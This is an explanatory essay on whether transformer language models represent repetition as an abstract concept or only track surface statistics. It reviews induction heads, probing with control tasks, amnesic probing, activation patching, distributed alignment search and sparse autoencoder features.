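# Do language models represent repetition and other abstract concepts, or only surface statistics of text?

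## The question and the parts of a transformer it concerns

A language model is a program that reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. Transformers are good at repeating text, though they sometimes repeat too much, and researchers disagree about what this ability consists of.

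Suppose a prompt contains the string *lamp seven oblique trout*, which presumably appears nowhere in the training data, and later repeats *lamp seven oblique*. A model has no reason to expect *trout* the first time, but it usually does the second time. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used repeated sequences of random tokens and found components even in small transformers that raise the probability of whatever came next last time. With ordinary text such as *the cat sat on the*, a model might produce *mat* from the prompt or from its training, and nobody could tell which. Random tokens avoid this confound from normal token statistics, as *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) points out.

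To predict the second *trout* correctly, the model might use an internal state that represents "this came before", or sameness in general. Or it might rely only on surface statistics, meaning regularities tied to particular tokens, such as which token tends to follow which. Each of these descriptions covers several different possibilities.

### What "repetition" can mean

At least four things go by this name, and evidence about one of them doesn't automatically carry over to the rest.

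- A token can recur. *The* turns up many times on any page of English. That is a fact about the text, and a model may or may not keep track of it.
- A model can copy a sequence, reproducing an earlier stretch of the prompt in order. Even this comes in two versions, since Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that models copy single tokens by one route and whole words by another.
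- Generated text can get stuck in a loop. A model's output becomes part of its own input, and once a phrase has come out a few times, the likeliest continuation may be the same phrase again. Copying may well contribute to this, but correctly continuing a string that a researcher supplied is a different behaviour, and success at it says little about when loops start.
- Two items can stand in the relation "same as". The sequences *ga na ga* and *li ti li* share no syllable, yet in both of them the first and third items match. A system that puts them in one class needs some way of treating the *ga* match and the *li* match alike.

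Sameness in this last sense is the abstract concept at issue. It is also the hardest to establish, because much of the copying a model can do does not obviously require it.

### What "surface statistics" can mean

The simplest case is a memorised word sequence. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". A statistic about two adjacent tokens is a bigram, and one about a run of n tokens is an n-gram. Older language models consisted of little else. They predicted each word from a short preceding stretch, usually five words or fewer, as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes. A table of n-grams has no useful entry for *oblique trout*, and any entry it does have is the same at the second appearance as at the first, so it cannot explain why the prediction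 improves. In ordinary text, the memorised continuation and the copied one are often the same, so it is harder to tell which the model is using.

A second kind of statistic comes from the current prompt. In this prompt, *trout* has followed *oblique* once and nothing else has. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard copying mechanism as working only from the bigram statistics of the context. To use these statistics at *oblique*, the model has to find the earlier places where the same token appeared and read off what came next. Unlike the pairing of *Barack* with *Obama*, this count can't be stored in a table fixed during training, because the prompt didn't exist then. The search also has to work for *lamp*, *seven* and any other token the prompt might contain; with a vocabulary of 50,000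 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs. Olsson and colleagues make the same point when they write that the rule applies "regardless of what A and B are". Counting within a prompt therefore depends on a comparison that works the same way for any token.

It is unclear how much this comparison supports the view that models represent abstract concepts. It might work for common tokens and fail for rare ones, which would make it look more like a large collection of separate detectors than one rule. A model could also compare tokens without representing the concept of repetition, just as a lock opens when the key fits even though no part of the lock represents fitting.

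People also use "surface statistics" to mean shortcuts, heuristics that happen to work on the training data. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) reviews two cases involving BERT, an early transformer. In the first, BERT did unexpectedly well on a test of argument comprehension, but its score fell to chance when researchers added altered examples, each negating one piece of an original, so that particular words no longer predicted the answer. In the second, BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and it relied on how much the two overlapped. It scored significantly below chance on a dataset designed to make that heuristic fail.

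The overlap case is awkward because overlap between two sentences is a kind of repetition. BERT apparently used as its shortcut any material that recurred across the pair, whatever the words were. Strictly, this falls outside the definition of surface statistics as regularities tied to particular tokens. A model can respond to repetition but still use it as a proxy for something else.

### The parts of the machine

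A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, using a learned matrix $W_E$. These vectors, one per token position, form the residual stream. Every later component reads from the stream and adds its result back in. Elhage and colleagues treat the stream as a communication channel. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so different components can store different information in it at the same time. At the end, another matrix, $W_U$, converts the vector at each position into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores are turned into probabilities for the next token.

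With no layers between the embedding and unembedding, the model is just $W_U W_E$, and its prediction depends only on the current token. At best, it can approximate bigram statistics. It gives *trout* the same probability after the first *oblique* as after the second, so predicting the repetition in the random string requires information from other positions.

That is the job of attention. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head computes three vectors from the stream by multiplying it with learned matrices:

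$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

These are the query, the key and the value. The head compares the query at the current position with the key at every position up to and including that one. It does so by taking their dot product, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. A function called softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. Leaving out a constant that scales the scores:

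$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l)}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The head then adds this output to the residual stream at position $i$.

Elhage and colleagues stress that the formula contains two separable operations. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which positions the head reads from, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it moves. This separation matters for repetition because a head can act on a match without recording in the stream that there was one. The dot product can test for "same token" if the matrices give each token a high score against itself, but the head may then write something quite different, such as the identity of a neighbouring token.

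Attention is followed by a feed-forward block (also called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron), which is made up of neurons. A block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries at one position and passes it through a nonlinear function. The resulting number, the neuron's activation, determines how much of a fixed vector the neuron adds back to the stream at that position. Neurons take no input directly from other positions, and the second *lamp* is the same token as the first. So if a neuron is active on the second and inactive on the first, it must be responding to something an attention head added there, setting aside information about position.

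A transformer alternates attention and feed-forward blocks through its layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers. Later layers use the output of earlier ones, so attention heads can work in sequence. The token induction head depends on this. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it.

### What the dispute is about

Much of the argument over whether language models are "just statistics" concerns meaning, and its conclusions don't apply to repetition. Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and the communicative intents that people can use it to evoke. A model trained only to predict strings sees expressions without the intents, so, they argue, it has nothing from which to learn the relation. They imagine an octopus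 that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two English speakers and learns to predict their replies well enough to pass for one of them in small talk. But when the other speaker is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because the patterns it has learned connect the word "stick" only with other words.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* puts this view more sharply, describing a language model as haphazardly stitching together "sequences of linguistic forms it has observed in its vast training data", without any reference to meaning.

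Even if all of this is right, sameness between two tokens is still a relation between forms, and the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment could learn it from text alone. Bender and Koller accept evidence that large models learn some formal structure, such as agreement between subject and verb. A model could represent repetition and understand nothing, so showing that it represents repetition would not refute them. The parrot description is easier to challenge, because no model saw the sequence *lamp seven oblique trout* in training. But that description concerns coherence and communicative intent, and it would be uncharitable to treat a random string as a counterexample to its main claim.

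An older dispute in psychology is much closer to this question. Marcus (2001), in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, asks whether the mind uses rules over variables, which are relations that hold whatever values the variables take. His main example is identity, $f(x) = x$. People shown the pairs 1010→1010, 0100→0100, 1110→1110 and 0000→0000 answer 1111 when asked what goes with 1111. The last digit was 0 in every example, so 1110 fits the evidence equally well, and some neural networks give that answer. Marcus doesn't count a lookup table as a rule, because it gives no output for an item outside the table.

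He also reports experiments that he and his colleagues ran on seven-month-old infants. The infants listened for two minutes to three-word "sentences" with either an ABA pattern (*ga na ga*) or an ABB pattern, in which the third item repeats the second. They then heard sentences made up entirely of new words, and they looked longer at the lights beside the speakers when the pattern was unfamiliar. Because the words were new, the infants couldn't have relied on memory for particular pairs of words.

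This does not establish that infants learn rules. Their perception may already mark each item as the same as or different from its neighbours, in which case ordinary statistics over those marks would carry over to new words with no further rule. The question is then where the marks come from, which researchers can examine more directly in a transformer than in an infant.

Marcus also doesn't claim that neural networks are incapable of all this. A network that spreads a variable over many units can represent identity but doesn't have to, and when it does, he counts it as implementing a rule. *Cognitive Architecture*, the opening chapter of the same book, sets aside whether networks use "symbols" as a matter of definition and focuses on which representations are available and what the system does with them. This seems the right way to frame the dispute, and it makes much of it an empirical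 question.

Some philosophers think research has begun to answer this question. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, take the token induction head as their first case. As they describe it, an early head stores the identity of the preceding token in its own part of the residual stream, and a later head looks it up there. The storage works the same way for any token, much as a variable in a program can hold different values. They think this computation does not depend on content and is "somewhat analogous" to the mechanisms that bind variables in classical symbolic systems. Yang and colleagues, who tested a language model on ABA and ABB rules with arbitrary tokens, go further and say their findings point toward a resolution of the long debate between symbolic and neural-network approaches.

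Millière and Buckner are right about the procedure, and that is enough to refute the idea that models only replay memorised word sequences. But at the position of *trout*, their variable holds the previous token, *oblique*, and nothing in the circuit as they describe it records that a match took place. Although the matching is abstract, the stored content is still a particular token. A critic could therefore accept the whole account and still deny that the model has any concept of repetition. Answering that critic would require evidence of a state that tracks sameness itself and that the model uses.

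### Which models the evidence comes from

Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from models whose internals researchers can inspect, and the strongest evidence comes from very small ones. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks. Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers over the course of training. They wanted to show that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They rate their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large models. Yang and colleagues studied a much larger model, Llama3-70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, but their evidence comes from that model alone.

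Millière and Buckner warned in 2024 that toy models may differ from full-scale ones in architecture, training objective and data as well as size. They also noted that developers of the most capable systems keep the weights private, so outside researchers can't examine them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) holds that the mechanism behind induction becomes more complex in larger models while its core principle stays the same. That is probably true for copying a random string, but it is a less reliable assumption for subtler behavior. Results from a two-layer toy model or Llama3-70B are not enough to show how a frontier model of 2026 handles repetition.

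## Telling a concept from something that merely accompanies it

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in the residual stream along which activations are high when a text repeats itself and low when it doesn't. So far this is only a correlation, even though it looks like the state that a critic of the induction-head account would want to see. Many other things go together with repetition. Repeated text is easier to predict than new text, comes later than the text it repeats, and in ordinary documents tends to be boilerplate, song lyrics or lists. A direction that tracked any of these would give much the same readings.

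Before calling the direction a representation of repetition, one should ask for five things.

| Requirement | What failure would mean | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| A simple classifier can read the property from the activations | The information is missing or deeply buried | Probes, checked against control tasks |
| The reading holds across different tokens and positions | There are separate detectors for particular words or places | Tokens and positions kept out of the probe's training data |
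| It does not respond to look-alikes | The direction tracks a correlate, such as predictability | Matched pairs of texts |
| The model uses it | The information is present, but nothing downstream depends on it | Amnesic probing, ablation, activation patching, distributed alignment search |
| It holds on new kinds of input | The finding is about one dataset | The same tests, run out of distribution |

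A property can easily meet some of these and fail others. The last one is a matter of degree, since any mechanism presumably breaks down on some input.

### Reading a property out

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. For a property with two values, a linear probe computes

$$P(\text{repeat} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

where $h$ is the residual stream vector at one position and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher leaves the language model as it is and fits only the vector $w$ and the number $b$, using labelled examples. The vector $w$ is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far $h$ extends along it. For a property with many values, a matrix takes the place of $w$ and a softmax takes the place of $\sigma$.

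When a probe scores well, the activations may contain the property, or the probe may have learned the task by itself from whatever the activations do contain. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation loses nothing about its input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. They proposed a control task to measure how much of a score comes from the probe. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every context. No fact about English links a word to its random tag, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the list. They then defined

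$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tested this on ELMo, a recurrent network that predates most of today's transformers. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The two probes would have seemed equivalent on the real task alone. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably help.

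Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but probes on the second layer were more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make words easier to identify, which helps a probe that memorises.

This explanation slightly weakens the premise of the control task, because it implies that the control score depends partly on the representation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't encode random labels. A representation that identifies each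 word contains what a probe needs to look up that word's random tag.

A random tag per word is the wrong control for repetition. The second *lamp* in a string is the same word as the first, so memorising words gives a probe little help in telling them apart. Position helps a great deal, because a repeat always comes after the original. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls for a similar problem. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will succeed, and copying succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, so a probe can solve it only by recovering the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes had a higher AUROC (the chance that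 a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) than the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were using information besides position.

Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents selectivity as a standard baseline. It goes too far in claiming that high selectivity shows that the representation encodes the target property. Training a probe on random labels reveals whether it memorises, but a highly selective probe may still be detecting a correlate of the property.

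### An invented example: repetition and predictability

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher collects 2,000 passages, half of which repeat some of their own earlier text, and trains a linear probe on one layer of a model to detect the repetition. The probe scores 93% on passages it wasn't trained on. A probe of the same kind trained on randomly assigned labels scores 51%. The difference, called selectivity, is 42 points. This looks like strong evidence that the model represents repetition.

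The researcher then trains a baseline whose only input is the probability the model gave to each token. The baseline scores 91%. When a passage starts to repeat, copying makes its tokens much easier to predict, so a run of high probabilities in the second half is nearly as good a sign of repetition as the activations are. The probe may therefore be detecting predictability rather than repetition, and its two extra points could come from a slightly better estimate of predictability. The random-label control cannot rule this out, because randomising the labels breaks their link with both predictability and repetition. The same problem applies to repetition neurons, since researchers identify them by comparing activity before and after text starts to repeat, and predictability rises at that point too.

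To separate the two, the researcher needs texts that are equally predictable and differ only in whether they repeat. One way is to use lines that the model knows by heart, such as the alphabet and the months of the year. Let each text consist of two lines, and use all four combinations:

| | Alphabet second | Months second |
|---|---|---|
| **Alphabet first** | repeats | does not repeat |
| **Months first** | does not repeat | repeats |

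The model can predict the rest of a familiar line from its start, whether or not the line has already appeared. The researcher checks this by measuring the probabilities and discards pairs in which they differ. Within each column, the second lines contain the same tokens, and padding puts them at the same positions. Each line also comes first in one repeating text and one non-repeating text, so the only way to tell whether a text repeats is to compare its two lines.

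In this design, no linear probe could get all four cases right if the activations only stored the first line in one set of dimensions and the second line in another, because whether the lines match can't be determined from a weighted sum of the two parts. So if a probe does get all four right, the model must already have computed the match, or something close to it.

On these texts the baseline falls to 50%. If the original probe falls to 54%, it was mostly detecting predictability. The model might still represent repetition in a way this probe missed, so the researcher should train a new one on the matched texts. If the original probe stays at 88%, predictability can't explain the result. The researcher would then try the probe on lines not used in training, such as a nursery rhyme, to see whether it works across different tokens.

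Matching removes only the confounds that someone has thought of. It also can't show whether the model does anything with the information.

### Taking a property away

Whether a model uses a property calls for a different kind of experiment. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing the property from the activations and seeing what happens to the model's predictions. Their procedure starts with an ordinary linear probe. In the simplest case, with a single direction $w$ of length 1, they remove the part of each activation that lies along it:

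$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w$$

The probe can no longer detect the information, but other directions may still carry it. The researchers therefore train a new probe on the altered activations, remove what it finds, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they run the model on what remains to get its prediction.

Removing anything from a model may damage it, so they also deleted an equal number of random directions for comparison. They ran these tests on BERT, starting with its representations of words it could see, which it reproduced correctly about 94% of the time.

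| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation between words | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

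The part-of-speech result is convincing because random removal did far less harm than removing part-of-speech information. When Elazar and colleagues restored the correct part-of-speech labels and retrained the later layers, accuracy recovered to 92.7%, which suggests that the missing labels caused most of the damage. They draw the same conclusion about grammatical relations, but the evidence for it is weak. Deleting 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions at random ruined its predictions, so removing information about grammatical relations could hardly do more damage.

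A probe could read phrase boundaries from BERT's representations with over 80% accuracy, against a guessing rate of about 59%, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's predictions at all. So BERT represented phrase boundaries, but its final prediction did not depend on them. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the information. When they repeated the test on masked words, which BERT has to predict from context, removal lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. A finding that BERT does not use a property therefore applies only to the layer and task tested.

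Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, and Elazar and colleagues studied BERT. Both models are old by now, but finding that a probe can read a property from a model's activations still does not show that the model uses it. Newer studies often begin with a probe and then change particular activations to see what effect this has.

Ablation is the bluntest of these interventions. A researcher chooses a component, such as one attention head, sets its output to zero or to its average over many texts, and measures what the model can no longer do. As with amnesic probing, the researcher should also ablate other components of the same kind for comparison. Ablation can also miss a component that matters, because normally inactive components later in the model can take over when a researcher switches it off, according to work cited in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023).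 The results may also be specific to the texts tested. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found that the effects of ablation on familiar and new data were only weakly correlated.

### Copying a state from one run to another

Ablation shows that a component matters without showing what it contributes. Activation patching is more specific. Makelov and colleagues illustrate it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris":

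1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and save the activation of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the saved one.
3. See whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If it does, the component probably helps the model to recall where a landmark is.

For repetition, the most useful test case has been a sentence-completion task called indirect object identification. After a text such as *Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to*, the model should answer *Mary*, which requires it to detect that one name has occurred twice and choose the other. The names here form an ABB pattern, which becomes ABA if the sentence starts with *John and Mary*. According to Makelov and colleagues' summary of earlier work on GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019, four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal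 that distinguishes the two orders. Later heads use this signal to attend to the right name and copy it.

Patching can show whether this signal encodes a name or a position. Suppose a researcher copies it from a sentence about Mary and John, where the answer is the first name, Mary, into a sentence about Anna and Tom, where the answer is the second name, Tom. The model might answer *Mary* if the signal contains the name, but it should answer *Anna*, which doesn't appear in the source sentence, if the signal contains only the position. This kind of experiment can separate an abstract variable from its content, which neither a probe nor an ablation does directly.

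A whole component usually encodes many variables, so patching it changes them all. Distributed alignment search looks for the part of a component that encodes just one. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as a form of activation patching in a transformed basis.

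1. The researcher writes down a simple causal model of the task. For the two names, it could be: determine whether the repeated name came first or second, then output the other one.
2. For each pair of inputs, a base and a source, the researcher works out what this causal model would output for the base if one variable took its value from the source. This is the counterfactual answer.
3. A search by gradient descent finds a subspace of the activations such that patching only that subspace makes the language model give the counterfactual answer.
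4. The researcher tests the subspace on new pairs.

In the notation of Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, the patched activation is

$$r_{\text{inv}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\, r_{\text{base}} + Q^\top Q\, r_{\text{src}}$$

The rows of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, and $Q^\top Q\,r$ is the part of $r$ that lies in the subspace they span. The formula keeps everything about the base outside that subspace and takes everything inside it from the source. The search adjusts $Q$ to raise the probability of the counterfactual answer. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of $N$ pairs on which the patched model gives the answer that the causal model predicts:

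$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\,\text{patched answer}_i = \text{counterfactual answer}_i\,\right]$$

A score of 100% means the causal model describes the network correctly under all the interventions tried. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) cautions that researchers normally estimate the score from randomly sampled inputs, because trying all of them is impractical. It also cautions that the measure assumes different variables occupy separate activations, which may not be true of real networks.

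An early result on sameness comes from *Finding Alignments*, which reports a subspace that perfectly matched the variable "these two are equal" and that the researchers could not break down into representations of the two items. The same method found a subspace for whether one word entails another, but that one did break down into information about which words were present. By its own criteria, then, the method can distinguish a representation of a relation from a record of the items related. The equality result came from a simple network trained for the task, so it shows that such a representation is possible but doesn't show that any language model has one.

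### When a patch works for the wrong reason

A successful patch seems to prove that the model uses the subspace. Makelov and colleagues argue that it doesn't, and their simplest example needs only three hidden units. The network receives a number $x$, sets its units to $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second would affect the output but is always zero. If we run the network on 5 and patch from that run into a run on 1, along a direction that mixes the first two units equally, the units in the second run change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, as if we had replaced the input. But the patch didn't change the third unit. It used the variation in the first unit to turn on the second, which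 is normally zero.

Many directions of neuron activity in a transformer's feed-forward block can have no effect on the block's output. In GPT-2 Small, each block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of neuron activity have no effect. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for the name-order signal in the feed-forward block of layer 8 and in the residual stream after that layer. Earlier work had found that this block contributes little to the task. They measured how much of the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names each patch removed. A patch that removes more than 100% of the gap makes the model prefer the wrong name on average, which is the intended effect.

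| What they patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The complete activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual-stream direction passed all three tests. For the residual stream, "disconnected" means the part that the three main name-copying heads don't read. In the feed-forward block, removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole block slightly favored the model's original answer. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random matrices, which contain no learned information about names. They call this kind of misleading effect an interpretability illusion.

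Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), from the group that developed distributed alignment search, reject the term "interpretability illusion". They make three main objections in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*.

Wu and colleagues first apply the test to the toy network. Makelov and colleagues themselves consider the third unit the faithful one, but its direction also has a part that the output ignores. When Wu and colleagues remove that part, patching from 5 into 1 yields 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the correct answer too. They think activations naturally vary in ways that later components ignore, and that a good description of a representation can include some of that variation.

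They also object to the measure. The patch in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, on a task that GPT-2 gets right 91.6% of the time, and they read this as a failure to find anything. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would close about half the gap in scores without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure on the grounds that several components often contribute to one signal, and three components with an effect of this size would change the answer.

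Wu and colleagues' last objection is to a further experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts. A direction fitted to one pair only has to force one answer, so its success doesn't show how the model recalls facts in general. Wu and colleagues want many training examples and separate test examples. In the name task, Makelov and colleagues had already tested on new names, objects and sentence templates.

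The two groups disagree more about the word "illusion" than about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they reached about 70% interchange accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward block. They too concluded that the block carries hardly any information about name order. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the toy network are artificial, since rotating the hidden layer makes the misleading direction the faithful one.

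A subspace that affects the output only when someone intervenes shouldn't count as a representation of repetition, because the claim is about what the model does with ordinary text. Wu and colleagues are right that the proposed test can give misleading results. It therefore makes sense to combine it with patching the complete component and with evidence about which components write the signal and which read it, as Makelov and colleagues did for the residual stream.

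The reply also shows that searching attention heads one at a time can miss a variable that is present in their combined output. Wu and colleagues looked for name order in each attention head of layer 8 separately, and every head scored 0%. The two heads that earlier work had singled out scored below 20% together, while the combined output of the attention block scored about 48%.

### How reliable the features of sparse autoencoders are

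Researchers use probes and alignment searches to look for a property they have chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require that choice. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then try to work out what each direction, or feature, responds to. A feature that is active only on repeated text may represent repetition or something that accompanies it.

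Finding a feature with one sparse autoencoder is not enough to show that the model uses the matching concept, because the feature may not appear when the autoencoder is trained again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They also found that features depended on the seed in three language models and with two datasets. The dependence was stronger for the TopK design, which they describe as state of the art, than for an older one. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up activation space, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

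The choice of dataset can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the texts that activate a neuron most strongly can suggest different interpretations in different datasets. That finding is about neurons, but people often label autoencoder features the same way, by looking at the texts that activate them most strongly.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each autoencoder feature was to have a similar counterpart in an independently trained autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface forms. A feature labeled "repetition" that appears in only one training run might therefore detect just a few particular strings.

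A model may still represent a concept even when different autoencoders find different features for it. In a synthetic setting where the true features were known, some features occupied several dimensions, and different autoencoders recovered the same subspace but divided it into different directions. If repetition takes up a few dimensions in a real model, two autoencoders could likewise learn entirely different features for it that span the same subspace. Comparing subspaces across several training runs would be a fairer test than looking for the same individual feature twice.

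Diera and Scherp (2026) combined several of these methods in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* They studied synonyms, antonyms and the relation between general and specific terms, such as *animal* and *dog*, in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. None of these relations is repetition, though synonymy is a kind of sameness. They placed word pairs from the WordNet dictionary in neutral sentences and trained linear probes to classify the relation. No word appeared in both the training and test sets. On Llama, probes on the best layer reached 98% for antonyms but only 74% for synonyms.

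They also reversed the word order, which should only change "more specific" to "more general". At the layer where Llama's probe best recognised specific terms, accuracy fell from 89% to 65%. The probe must have relied partly on something other than which word was more specific, perhaps on how closely the two words were related. The matched texts in the invented example are meant to expose the same kind of weakness.

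Diera and Scherp then selected the autoencoder features with the largest weights in the probe, 256 of 32,768 for Llama. Switching them off changed the probe's answer from correct to incorrect for 62% of antonym pairs and 24% of synonym pairs. Adding them to unrelated pairs raised the share of those pairs that the probe classified as the intended relation by 66 to 79 percentage points. Random sets of features had less than a tenth of the effect. In GPT-2, the selected features had very little effect.

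These are effects on the probe. Diera and Scherp say that they did not measure the model's own predictions, so the experiment does not show that Llama uses the features. The test is also somewhat circular, because the features were chosen by their weight in a probe and then shown to affect that probe. The random control rules out the possibility that any 256 features would have the same effect, but it can't remove the circularity.

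Diera and Scherp also ran a small test of Llama on new kinds of input. With an unfamiliar sentence template, the probes' average accuracy across layers fell from 72% to 47%, while the best layer still reached 92%. They conclude that the information was still present and that the probes had become badly calibrated. This may be true, but picking the best of 32 layers after seeing the test results inflates the score, and the test changed only the sentence around the two words.

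## Copying a token that appeared earlier

Given *lamp seven oblique trout lamp seven oblique*, a model uses two attention heads in different layers to predict that *trout* comes next. Elhage and colleagues worked out how the heads do this by examining the weights of a two-layer transformer without feed-forward blocks. Olsson and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

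### The two steps

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At each position, it attends to the previous token and copies that token's identity into a separate part of the current position's residual stream. The position of the first *trout* then holds the information that its own token is *trout* and the token before it was *oblique*.

The head in the later layer is the token induction head. It computes its query from the current token and its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. At the second *oblique*, the query matches the key at *trout*, because *trout* came right after *oblique* last time. The value comes from *trout* itself, so the head copies *trout* forward and raises its probability.

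An idealised version fits in one line. Let $t_j$ be the token at position $j$, and let $e(t)$ be a vector of length 1 that stands for token $t$, with the vectors of different tokens perpendicular to each other. (A real model has too few dimensions for this, so its vectors overlap a little.) Then

$$q_i = \beta\, e(t_i), \qquad k_j = e(t_{j-1}), \qquad v_j = e(t_j)$$

The score $q_i \cdot k_j$ is $\beta$ if the token before position $j$ is the same as the current token, and 0 otherwise. In the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, an induction head that finds no earlier occurrence attends to a special marker at the start of the text and does nothing. To imitate this, suppose that the marker scores 3 against every query and has a value of zero, and let $\beta$ be 6. These numbers are only illustrative. At the second *oblique*, the head computes the following:

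| Position | Token | Token before it (the key) | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | none | 3 | 0.047 |
| 1 | *lamp* | start marker | 0 | 0.002 |
| 2 | *seven* | *lamp* | 0 | 0.002 |
| 3 | *oblique* | *seven* | 0 | 0.002 |
| 4 | *trout* | *oblique* | 6 | 0.939 |
| 5 | *lamp* | *trout* | 0 | 0.002 |
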